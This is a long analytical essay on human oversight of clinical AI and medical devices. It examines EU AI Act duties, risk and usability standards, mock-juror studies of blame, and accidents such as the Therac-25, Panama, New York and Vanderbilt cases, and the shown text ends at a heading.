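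The second item is unusual because it requires developers to help people stay aware of a psychological tendency. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. It also examines how hard the requirement would be to enforce. An inspector would struggle to confirm that a radiologist still has automation bias in mind at the end of a shift, even if the manual has a paragraph about it.

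Article 14 does not require a clinician to verify every output. The Act explicitly requires such verification only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Copying this rule into medicine might achieve little unless the second check were more independent than the one in Edmonton.

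### What Article 26 asks of hospitals

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital that uses a high-risk system, called a "deployer", to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is closer to Leveson's rule than anything in the Cures Act, because it sets conditions on the assignment. A hospital would break the law if it gave the task to a junior doctor who was not allowed to overrule the tool.

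The list does not mention time. A court might read it into "support", but activeMind.legal's *Article 26* shows that the next paragraph leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. Neither article expressly requires anyone to compare how long a careful check takes, which the provider may know, with how long the hospital knows its staff have.

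The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 26 still requires hospitals to train the people they assign to oversight.

### The postponement to August 2028

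These high-risk duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed their start for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education.

Even then, many tools may be exempt. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a system already on the market on the relevant date must meet the new requirements only if its design later changes substantially, and that the amendments do not define "substantial". A hospital could therefore buy a diagnostic tool in early 2028 and use it for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

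The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the technical standards for high-risk systems are late, which has made compliance more burdensome than lawmakers expected. It also allows the European Commission to limit AI Act requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection. Manufacturers' associations did not get their wish for device law to be the only route to compliance, but Taylor Wessing reports that a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent. By 2028, existing medical device rules may therefore matter more to a clinician than Article 14 of the AI Act.

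### "The clinician must check" as a safety measure

Manufacturers usually manage the risks of a medical device under ISO 14971, an international standard. It is voluntary, but regulators accept it as evidence of good practice. It ranks the ways of reducing a risk in much the same order as the European device regulation, and Multidata's planning software shows how the ranking works:

1. **Safe design.** The software could have calculated the correct dose whichever way a physicist traced the blocks.
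2. **Protective measures.** It could have rejected a double loop or displayed a warning.
3. **Information and training.** The manual told users to verify the results by independent means.

Multidata relied on instructions to users. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may do so only for risks that inherently safe design and protective measures cannot practicably reduce. It must also verify that each measure works and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A manufacturer that writes "the clinician must check the output" therefore needs evidence that clinicians will do so.

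The claim can make a large difference to the estimated risk. Suppose an AI tool is wrong in 1 case in 50:

- If clinicians catch 90 percent of the errors, a wrong output gets past them in 1 case in 500.
- If they catch 45.5 percent, the share of wrong suggestions that the most experienced radiologists overcame in the mammography experiment, one gets past them in about 1 case in 92.

The second figure may be too pessimistic for real practice, but a manufacturer that assumes 90 percent without testing it could underestimate the risk more than fivefold.

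The usability standard IEC 62366-1 provides a way to test whether clinicians notice wrong outputs. Under its definitions, a clinician who looks at a wrong output and accepts it has made a use error during normal use. The manufacturer must identify the situations in which such errors could cause harm, improve the design, and then evaluate the finished product with representative users. If safety depends on clinicians noticing wrong outputs, a sensible evaluation would include wrong outputs for them to review.

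The standard is stricter about consciously disregarding a safety instruction, which it classifies as abnormal use. This category includes a radiologist who approves the software's output without looking at the image, but not one who studies the image and misses the error. A hospital can push its staff into abnormal use by giving them too many images to read.

These standards also show a weakness in the American exemption. Software qualifies partly because a professional can review its recommendations. But once it qualifies, it is not a device, so device law gives its developer no reason to test whether professionals can do this. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases" to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition.

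### Whether anyone has to test the check

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that clinicians' oversight rests on a "fragile assumption" about their ability to catch errors. They add that many tools are unregulated, often including the risk scores that hospitals develop for their own emergency departments and the general-purpose chatbots that primary care doctors use.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, apply the objection to Article 14, which they say gives no detailed guidance on how to make oversight effective. They imagine a clinic that introduces a fast, accurate tool for detecting sepsis or planning cancer treatment. The clinic reduces its physicians' role to approving or flagging the tool's suggestions, and gives each physician more patients because reviewing takes less time than a full assessment. Most physicians would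 probably accept whatever the tool suggested. Oversight would then become a hollow requirement that "primarily serves to identify someone to be held accountable".

The FDA excludes urgent decisions because of automation bias, and it advises developers to put the most important information first to avoid overloading the reader. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a manufacturer to prove that they can. The technical standards, which are late, might specify how to do so. Until they do, a manufacturer can argue that clear instructions and an override button are enough.

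Giorgetti and colleagues support human oversight. They argue that it keeps decisions in line with patients' wishes, preserves physicians' autonomy and helps catch errors, if physicians have training and enough time. The point about patients' wishes is persuasive, but oversight can serve those wishes without catching errors. For example, a doctor can learn that her patient would refuse chemotherapy without noticing that the tool has recommended the wrong drug.

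*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a proposal by Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms. Under this proposal, institutions would have to justify and evaluate an AI system before adopting it, and then submit it to democratic review. A public vote on every hospital's software would be impractical, but requiring the hospital to justify its choice would put the burden of proof on the organisation that sets the operator's workload.

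The evidence need not be expensive to collect. ISMP Canada's short test was enough to reproduce the Edmonton error. Showing that a check works takes more effort. If clinicians caught all 29 planted errors in a test, each independent of the others, a manufacturer could be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 90 percent of errors of that kind (0.9²⁹ = 4.7 percent). The manufacturer would have to run the test at the pace of a normal working day, because clinicians with unlimited time would probably catch more.

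## Why blame settles on the operator

Giorgetti and colleagues fear that clinicians will oversee AI tools mainly so that there is somebody to hold accountable. Operators of older devices have sometimes ended up in that position, but not always:

| Case | Outcome for the operators | When somebody traced the fault in the device or its data |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | No known finding against any of them | April 1986, ten months after the first overdose |
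| Panama | Two physicists convicted, one acquitted | 2001, three years before the trial |
| Edmonton | No published finding against either nurse | Within months of the patient's death |
| Bridgend | Two nurses acquitted; three others had pleaded guilty | During the trial, after the guilty pleas |

In Panama and Bridgend, prosecutors alleged that the operators had broken rules. The Therac-25's operators had used the console as they normally did, and the investigators in Edmonton were trying to find causes rather than assign blame. Four well-documented cases cannot show how often operators are blamed, but they help test the usual explanations for why it happens.

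### The last person to act

The operator, who presses the key or starts the pump, is usually the last person to act before the patient is hurt. The designer may have made his mistake years earlier. An experiment on cars suggests that blame depends less on this order than on whether a human or a machine made the error.

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad and Levine (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each shared-control car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be human or machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

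In some crashes, both drivers made mistakes. The main driver stayed on course towards the pedestrian instead of swerving, and the second driver did not intervene. Participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in the first two studies, and between 3 and 11 points higher in three later ones. Acting last made no consistent difference, although the last driver to act received slightly lower ratings in the first two studies.

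The gap arose mainly because people blamed a machine less when it shared control with a human. For the same behaviour, a machine scored 68 for blame when its backup was another machine and 57 when its backup was a human.

When only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver far more, whether it was a human or a machine. This finding connects Leveson's claim about blame to her rule about verification. If a machine fails and nobody has asked the operator to check it, only the machine has erred. Once a procedure makes the operator responsible for checking, failing to notice the fault looks like a second error, and people may blame the machine less.

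An experiment with 199 American mock jurors gives this idea some support. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether each party to an accident involving generative AI had an obligation to prevent the harm, and whether it had the capacity to. They ranked parties with both highest, parties with one next, and parties with neither lowest. The higher-ranked party received at least as much fault in 84 percent of comparisons, against 58 percent when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. If jurors judge nurses the same way, a written duty to verify could increase a nurse's share of the fault even when she cannot carry it out. However, the researchers did not test the effect of obligation by itself.

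People sometimes blame the machine more than the human. Nguyen and colleagues cite another driving experiment, by Franklin and colleagues, in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. Participants in such studies also know exactly what the machine did wrong, while hospital investigators often do not.

### Errors that look obvious afterwards

Hindsight bias is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overestimate how easy it was to predict. One of the nurses who tested the Edmonton pump thought the wrong rate made sense until she learned the true one. Anyone who reads the accident report already knows the rate was wrong.

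Hindsight also affects which evidence people select. When Borrás chose a dose map to show what the Panamanian physicists had missed, she already knew which maps were wrong.

An AI tool that was right can make a clinician's mistake look more obvious still. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. One case concerned a bleed in a stroke patient's brain:

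| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and a known share of its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. A harsher verdict is partly reasonable when the AI found the bleed, because its warning gave her a reason to look again. But a jury hears only about the warning she wrongly dismissed, not the false alarms she correctly dismissed that month. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people think of AI as magic. Telling people about the AI's errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

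A second experiment from the same group, published in March 2026, suggests that jurors also care about how the radiologist worked. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty of care when she looked at the scan only once, after the AI's warning, compared with 53 percent when she had also read it beforehand. Her conclusion and the patient's injury were the same in both versions, so the jurors credited her for the extra, independent reading.

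The patient was harmed in every version of these cases, so the experiments cannot measure hindsight bias. Measuring it would require comparing these jurors with others who judged the same decision without knowing the outcome, or after learning that the outcome was good.

Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, argues that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, a survey of 65 radiologists, 21 said they were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the tool.

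The penalty for disagreeing depends partly on the AI's advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people in the United States and Germany about a doctor whose cancer patient was harmed by chemotherapy. They rated the reasonableness of the doctor's choice of dose from 1 to 7. The American averages were:

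| The AI recommended | The doctor accepted | The doctor rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The standard dose | 5.45 | 4.74 |
| A nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 5.03 |

The patient received a nonstandard dose in two of the four versions, once because the doctor followed the AI's advice and once because the doctor rejected its advice to give the standard dose. The doctor's average score was 5.16 for following the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians, the group from which German courts choose their experts, made a similar distinction, while German laypeople did not. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants mostly thought the doctor had acted reasonably, even after a bad outcome.

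### Faults that investigators cannot reproduce

After an accident, a technician usually tests the machine. If it works, the operator becomes the obvious suspect, but a test can miss a real fault. AECL's engineers spent a day testing the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, without reproducing its fault. On an infusion pump, long, firm key presses did not reproduce key bounce, in which one press registers more than once.

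A clean test is weak evidence that a device works when the fault is rare. Suppose a pump's keypad misregisters 1 entry in 1,000 and a technician makes 100 test entries. The chance that he sees no fault and writes "no fault found" for the defective pump is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent.

This explanation does not fully account for the Panama case. The IAEA reproduced the software's error and published its account in 2001, but the court still convicted two of the physicists in 2004. The court could accept that the software was faulty and also find that the physicists should have checked its results.

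### What only the manufacturer knows

A hospital may see only one accident of a particular kind, while the manufacturer receives complaints from all its customers. An accident is easier to attribute to one person's carelessness when it seems to be the first of its kind. AECL knew about the injury in Hamilton when it told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar incidents. Multidata had received at least six complaints about calculation errors by the time the FDA inspected it.

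The manufacturer also has the source code and test results that investigators need to confirm a suspected fault. English courts have a partial remedy, which Berz (2026) explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*. Judges may draw conclusions against a party that fails to preserve or disclose information under its control. This helps a patient suing the developer or a hospital that kept poor records, but it would do less for a nurse at a disciplinary hearing where the manufacturer is absent.

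### Forms that separate people from machines

Amoore observed that many investigators look for either a device error or a user error. A badly designed keypad on a working pump fits neither description well. In *The importance of equipment design in patient safety*, Pickup (2023) writes that incident reports in the British health service often mislabel problems with the use of equipment as "human error". She wrote this for England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, whose national inquiries often found that the interaction between staff and equipment had contributed to an accident, though she gives no count.

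If a pump accident is wrongly recorded as a nurse's error, her manager will probably retrain her and leave the pump in use. When the same thing happens to another nurse, the earlier report will look like evidence that nurses are careless with pumps.

Pickup also says the health service relies on staff to notice risks in their equipment and work around them. Safety engineers aim to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", but she jokes that hospitals accept devices "as long as staff can prevent" errors. These workarounds hide a bad design while they work. When one fails, the nurse's failure is easier to see than the design that made the workaround necessary.

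### Prosecutors need a defendant

A criminal court decides whether each defendant committed an offence, and it cannot convict software. In many countries, prosecutors can charge a company over a death, but they usually have to prove serious failures in how the company was run, which is harder than showing that an employee typed the wrong number.

In Panama, the physicists had changed their method in a particular month, and the patients' charts showed the results. The software's flaw came from the combined work of designers, testers and complaint handlers at Multidata, a company in another country. This difference may help explain why prosecutors charged three physicists and nobody at the company, although the prosecutor did not give it as his reason. In Bridgend, the database attached a staff identity to each reading, which gave the police names to investigate, but nothing in it showed who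 was responsible for the system's failure to keep a reliable record.

### How often operators are wrongly blamed

The FDA's *White Paper* (2010), the best-known official review of infusion pump accidents, supports Leveson's view that design is often at fault. The agency received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving the pumps from 2005 through 2009. Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in those years, 14 of them in the most serious class. The FDA found problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and concluded that many appeared to come from poor design and engineering.

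The most common problems included software defects, confusing screens, and mechanical or electrical failures. The FDA said that design deficiencies could cause harm directly or contribute to user error. For example, some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. If the pump calculates the dose from the weight in kilograms, a nurse who enters pounds gives 2.2 times the intended dose.

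These findings do not show how often operators were wrongly blamed. The FDA did not say how many cases "many" meant, and it did not count how often hospitals had held the operator responsible. Suppose design contributed to 600 of every 1,000 reported events. The FDA would have reached the same conclusion whether hospitals had blamed the operator in 50 of those 600 or in 500. The reports are also not a random sample of accidents, and a single recall can follow one report or thousands.

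To measure the rate, researchers would have to randomly sample incidents that hospitals had attributed to operators and have engineers examine the devices without knowing the original conclusion. They would also need a rule for cases in which both the nurse and the design contributed. Incident databases may not hold enough detail for this. Amoore's often did not, so his figures, like the FDA's, do not establish the rate.

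### Moral crumple zones and liability sinks

Two terms describe an operator who takes the consequences of a machine's failure, but they refer to different consequences.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how a person with limited control over an automated system is blamed when it fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator protects the technology's reputation by taking the blame.

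The term "liability sink" comes from *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024). A heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Similarly, a clinician becomes a liability sink if she absorbs the legal liability for an AI tool's recommendation that she had no part in producing. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a group of hospitals in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" among his competing interests in the article.

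Elish's term, "moral crumple zone", concerns responsibility in general and covers any automated system, while "liability sink" concerns legal liability for AI. Either can occur without the other. A nurse whose colleagues blame her for a pump's fault is a moral crumple zone even if nobody sues her. A doctor can be a liability sink even if all her colleagues blame the software, because a court may still find her negligent for following it.

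Both terms assume that the operator had little control, so anyone using them has to establish that first. Neither term fits the physicists in Panama well, because they could have recalculated the treatment times. Elish's description better fits the Bridgend nurse whom the hospital disciplined on the basis of its database, because she had no control over which readings the system kept.

A mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues shows how blame can move from a machine to a person. The jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again among the other three.

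One juror first assigned 10 percent of the blame to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. The juror later dropped the AI's share to zero, cut the company's to 30, and raised the user's to 45 and the victim's to 25. The company would have had 55 percent if it had taken over the AI's share.

In 71 of the 97 sets of answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent), some of its share moved to the user or the victim. Part of this shift was inevitable, because the remaining shares had to add up to 100 without the AI. When the researchers allowed for that, blame still moved in 26 of 95 sets (27 percent). Some of these changes may be second thoughts, since no comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list. The scenarios, which included a voice-cloning scam and deleted business files, were also very different from hospital accidents.

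### Why a patient may prefer to sue the clinician

In England, according to Lawton and colleagues, a patient who sues an AI tool's developer must identify and prove a defect in the product, which is difficult and expensive. The main product liability statute dates from 1987 and does not seem to cover software sold without hardware. A negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence. It also gives the patient access to the hospital's money, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence. But the hospital pays only if the court finds the clinician at fault. The clinician can ask the developer to contribute, but then faces the same difficulty in proving a defect, and the developer's contract may rule out such a claim.

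American law protects some manufacturers more directly. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a device that has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. A patient injured by such a device may have only the clinician and the hospital left to sue. Under *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), this protection does not extend to devices cleared because they are substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Almost all AI devices have taken this second route, so *Riegel* protects few AI developers.

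The clinician's presence may protect developers from liability. American courts have hesitated to apply product liability to healthcare software, partly because a professional makes the final decision. In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello, a professor of law and medicine, advises that tools with a human in the loop may be more likely to make hospitals and clinicians liable. She also expects a poor, opaque tool to attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, since lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque tool caused the harm. Developers' disclaimers can move liability to users, so she advises hospitals to negotiate these terms before buying a tool.

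The European Union is making it easier to sue developers. Nguyen and colleagues note that strict liability will apply to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a patient will have to prove that the product was defective, but not that the developer was careless. The EU withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which Berz says treated a clinician's reliance on AI advice as an ordinary negligence problem. Berz thinks that English clinicians should remain legally accountable, but that a doctor is not negligent merely for disagreeing with a tool that is more accurate on average.

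Courts have decided very few cases about clinical AI, so most of this is prediction. Patients also do not always choose the easiest defendant to sue. The Kennestone patient sued the Therac-25's manufacturer as well as the hospital, and the TruDi lawsuits in Texas are about the device.

### The case for holding operators responsible

Some operators are careless, and a few are dishonest. A nurse who invents glucose readings is at fault even if the hospital's database is unreliable. Operators also differ in skill, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment did. A hospital that blamed every mistake on design would have no reason to retrain weaker radiologists or stop a dangerous one from practising.

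Removing personal responsibility could also hurt patients financially. If a hospital is liable only when an employee was negligent, a patient who cannot show negligence may receive no compensation unless she has another legal claim against the hospital or the manufacturer.

The prospect of blame can also improve a procedure. The jurors in the Penn State report were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before she saw the AI's result. A hospital that wants to reduce its legal risk therefore has a reason to ask for that extra reading, which also gives the patient an independent check. This incentive works only for things the radiologist or the hospital can change. Blaming the Therac-25's operators would have given them no way to detect a beam set for the wrong mode.

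### Just culture, and what it misses

Many hospitals try to separate honest mistakes from misconduct with a "just culture" policy. Versions differ, but a common one has three categories:

| Conduct | Example | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error: she did not intend the action | A nurse types 100 instead of 10 | Support her and look for causes in the system |
| At-risk behaviour: she took a shortcut without recognising the danger, or thought it was justified | A physicist traces several shielding blocks as one | Coach her and remove the reason for the shortcut |
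| Reckless behaviour: she knowingly ignored a serious and unjustifiable risk | A nurse signs for a check that she never made | Discipline her |

Under the policy, the response to an error depends on the operator's choice rather than the patient's injury, which should reduce the effect of hindsight. Two nurses who make the same slip are treated the same way, even if one patient dies and the other is unharmed.

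But a manager has to know what the operator did before she can classify it, and an undiscovered design fault can leave her with the wrong facts. If key bounce adds a digit to a pump's log, for example, the manager would probably call it human error and treat the nurse kindly. The nurse's record would still show a mistake she did not make, and the faulty pump would go back to the ward.

The result can be much worse when a false record makes the nurse look dishonest. If a database has lost a genuine glucose reading, the nurse's paper note of it looks invented. Inventing a reading is deliberate, so the policy would recommend discipline. The policy would correctly classify what the nurse appears to have done, but the nurse might never have done it.

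Managers often also apply a substitution test, in which they consider whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same in that situation. This works well when a design misleads most people. It can fail when a fault is intermittent, because a nurse's colleagues may have used the same model for years without trouble, which makes her look unusually careless. When a fault affects many people, the test should point towards the system, but in Bridgend the prosecution suspected collusion.

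## What an operator needs before verification can be assigned

Leveson's rule about verification is a claim about both safety and fairness, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. A check prevents harm only if the checker can tell faulty output from correct output in time to act.
2. An operator can do this only with information that the fault has not corrupted.
3. It is unfair to hold a person to a duty she cannot perform.

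It follows that giving an operator the job of verification without a means of detection adds blame but no safety.

Almost by definition, a check works only if the checker can recognise an error. People checking each other are an exception, because a nurse may take more care if she knows a colleague will look over her work, even if the colleague notices nothing. An operator's checking does not make a machine more reliable in this way, and its designers may even take less care if they expect the operator to catch its faults.

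A fault seldom corrupts all the information an operator receives. In the Panama radiotherapy accident, the planning software gave the wrong treatment times, but it also drew an oddly shaped dose map. An operator can therefore sometimes catch an error from the machine's output, though she may not know beforehand which parts to trust.

The premise about fairness does not cover people who made themselves unable to do the job. A surgeon who operates while too drunk to verify anything is still to blame. A nurse who skipped the training her hospital offered is also to blame, though less so.

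The first two premises imply that the assignment adds no safety. Whether it adds blame depends on how people react to a written duty, and the mock-juror study by Nguyen and colleagues is only indirect evidence about that.

### Six conditions for a workable check

To recognise an error, an operator needs a signal that differs between correct and faulty output and that the fault cannot corrupt. She will still miss the error if her attention is elsewhere or if she does not know what the signal means. To prevent the harm, she also needs time to act and the authority to stop the machine.

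The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which advises on radiation safety, collected accidents in which one or more of these conditions failed. Its *Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies*, an early version of *ICRP publication 112* (2009), describes a French hospital that stopped its independent checks when it changed its equipment. In 2004 the hospital replaced the metal wedges that shaped the beam for prostate cancer treatment with "dynamic" wedges, in which the machine imitates a metal wedge by moving part of the collimator, its beam-shaping device. Until then, staff had recalculated each treatment separately and measured the dose with detectors. They dropped both checks for the new technique because the calculation software could not handle it and the detector readings would have been harder to interpret. The planners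 then selected the wrong kind of wedge in the software, and at least 23 patients received 20 to 35 percent too much radiation.

Those planners also lacked knowledge. The software was in English, and the correct option was labeled "EW", for "enhanced dynamic wedge", which not all of them understood. Two of them had received two brief demonstrations of the software.

The knowledge an operator needs includes the machine's history. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force programme that requires contractors to tell operators about a system's hazards and past failures. They thought the programme impractical for commercial products, but suggested that governments could make manufacturers provide similar information. The staff at Yakima would have learned about the patient in Hamilton from such a report.

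An operator needs the authority to have their findings acted on, as well as the authority to switch the machine off. At another clinic in ICRP's collection, physicists testing a new machine that irradiates tissue during surgery found that two identical attachments differed by 20 percent in output. The manufacturer's engineer thought they had measured wrongly, and this opinion prevailed over their measurement. Some time later, the company realised that it had supplied the wrong calibration file for one of the attachments. The harm was slight because the radiation did not penetrate far.

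Stopping should also be easy. Leveson recommends that designers make it easy to reach or keep a safe state and hard to reach a dangerous one. The Therac-25 instead made it easy to take a risk, because the operator could resume treatment after a pause by pressing one key.

### Bainbridge on watching a machine that rarely fails

Attention is the hardest condition for a hospital to supply. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the jobs that the designers could not work out how to automate, including watching the automation. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.

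She also questioned whether an operator can check a computer that makes better or faster decisions than the operator does. The operator cannot follow each decision in detail and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. The endocrinologist who disagrees with an AI tool about a thyroid nodule is in much the same position.

Later research casts doubt on how general these problems are. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied professional nuclear plant operators in a simulator. They did not find the expected trade-off, in which more automation improves routine work but leaves operators worse at handling automation failures. The half-hour limit also hardly applies to a nurse who checks a pump once before starting it, so it does not explain the accident in Edmonton. It applies better to a radiotherapist who watches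 similar screens all day.

### The chance that an error gets past the check

The value of a check depends on two probabilities:

chance of undetected harm = chance of the error × chance that the check misses it, given that error

In symbols, this is P(E) × P(M | E), where E is the error, M is a miss, and the vertical line means "given". The formula applies only if every undetected error harms the patient.

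Suppose, for illustration, that a department gives 20,000 treatments a year and its machine delivers the wrong dose in 1 of every 1,000, or 20 a year. Operators can check the dose with an independent measurement, which misses 10 percent of these errors, or by rereading a display that looks the same whether the dose is right or wrong. With either check, they also stop 1 percent of correct treatments because something seems odd.

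| Check | Wrong doses caught | Wrong doses missed | Correct treatments stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Independent measurement | 18 | 2 | About 200 |
| Rereading the faulty display | 0.2 | 19.8 | About 200 |

The operators who reread the display stop 1 percent of doses, whether the dose is right or wrong. Their check is as disruptive as the measurement but barely better than no check.

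The words "given that error" matter because a check can catch most errors of one kind and miss nearly all of another. Suppose 15 of the 20 wrong doses come from typing mistakes that appear on the screen, and the display hides the other 5. An operator who notices 90 percent of the typing mistakes and 1 percent of the hidden errors catches about 13.6 wrong doses a year. The department could truthfully report that its check catches two-thirds of all errors, even though it misses 99 percent of the hidden ones.

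### New York, 2005: a plan without its collimator instructions

In March 2005 a radiotherapy clinic began treating a patient for cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. ICRP's technical account does not name the clinic, but it matches the accident at St. Vincent's Hospital in Manhattan that the New York Times described in 2010.

The patient was receiving intensity-modulated radiotherapy, in which a collimator with many metal leaves shapes the beam, and the leaves move during treatment to give different parts of the tumour different doses. Because the leaves block some of the radiation, the machine has to produce more than it would for an open beam. If the leaves stay open while the machine produces this higher output, the patient receives a large overdose.

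The staff tested the original plan on the machine and gave four sessions correctly. Then a doctor asked for changes to protect nearby organs, and a dosimetrist, who prepares treatment plans, revised the plan. The software had to save the beam's intensity pattern, a reference image, and the instructions for the leaves, in that order.

The image failed to save. The software displayed an error message that it could not access a file and that the disk might be full, with a prompt to save the changes before the program closed. The dosimetrist pressed "Yes" and the program froze. According to ICRP's reconstruction, the dosimetrist then forced it to close. The database kept the intensity pattern and part of the image but had never received the leaf instructions.

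Seconds later the dosimetrist opened the plan on another workstation. The software calculated a dose distribution from the intensity pattern and saved it, although the plan had no leaf instructions. The machine then treated the patient with the collimator open at three sessions, delivering 13 gray each time and 39 gray in total. A typical session delivers about 2 gray. The staff tested the new plan only after the third session, and the test immediately showed that the leaf instructions were missing.

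### What the New York staff could have detected

The dosimetrist could have noticed that the planning screen showed no leaf outline around the treatment area. But the dose distribution probably looked right, because the software had calculated it from the intended pattern. The error message contained nothing about the leaves.

A physicist could have run a much better check by measuring the dose in a phantom before the first session. This would have tested the beam itself, without relying on the dosimetrist to notice anything. ICRP writes that this test "would definitely discover" the error. It is unclear whether a physicist reviewed the new plan.

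The radiotherapists reportedly had a screen that showed the open collimator during all three treatments. Unlike the Therac-25's dose display, this screen was accurate. But an open collimator is correct for some patients, so the screen could reveal the error only to someone who knew that the leaves should have been moving for this patient.

The main argument for blame is that someone left out the test, which could have prevented the accident entirely. According to ICRP, the clinic's procedure required the test whenever staff produced a new plan. The Times described it as customary rather than mandatory, which would make leaving it out less clearly a breach. The radiotherapists also had three opportunities to look at the screen, and stopping during the first session would have spared the patient at least two-thirds of the overdose.

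The case against blaming the operators is that the software accepted a plan with an essential part missing, and the machine then delivered it. The computer could have detected this simply by checking whether an intensity-modulated plan contained any leaf instructions. ICRP notes that computer crashes are not unusual, and suggests that staff may follow a procedure for new plans but forget it when they change an existing one. The New York patient had already received four correct sessions, which made the treatment seem familiar.

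The person responsible for the test is therefore open to serious criticism, provided the test was required and the hospital allowed time for it. The criticism of the radiotherapists is weaker. To justify it, an investigator would have to show that the hospital had taught them to watch the leaves and that they could do so while also watching the patient.

### Vanderbilt, 2017: a paralysing drug from a dispensing cabinet

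Charlene Murphey, 75, was a patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville with bleeding in her brain. On 26 December 2017, while waiting for a scan, she asked for something to ease her claustrophobia. Her doctor ordered the sedative Versed (midazolam), but a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles and leaves a patient unable to breathe without ventilation.

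ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* reconstructs the error from a federal report. Vaught went to an automated drug dispensing cabinet and typed "VE" under Murphey's name. The cabinet found nothing, because it was searching by generic name. She then used the override, which gives access to drugs a pharmacist has not approved for the patient. She typed "VE" again and selected the first result, vecuronium. The screen displayed a message in a red box that the drug should be linked to an urgent order.

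Vaught didn't need the override. The text of the federal report in ZDoggMD's *Incident Report 203* shows that the pharmacy had approved the Versed order at 2:49 pm, ten minutes before she took the vecuronium. A search for "midazolam" would probably have found the right drug.

She noticed that the vial contained a powder and turned it over to read the mixing instructions on the back. She did not read the drug's name on the front, and she did not recognise that Versed comes only as a liquid. The vial carried the words "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT" around its top. After injecting the drug, she left for another task in the emergency department.

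A radiology technician occasionally looked at Murphey through a camera. Her eyes were closed, and the technician assumed she was relaxing or the lights bothered her. The picture was not sharp enough to show that her chest had stopped moving. About 25 to 30 minutes after the injection, a hospital transporter found her unresponsive. She died the next day, after the hospital withdrew life support.

### What Vaught could have detected

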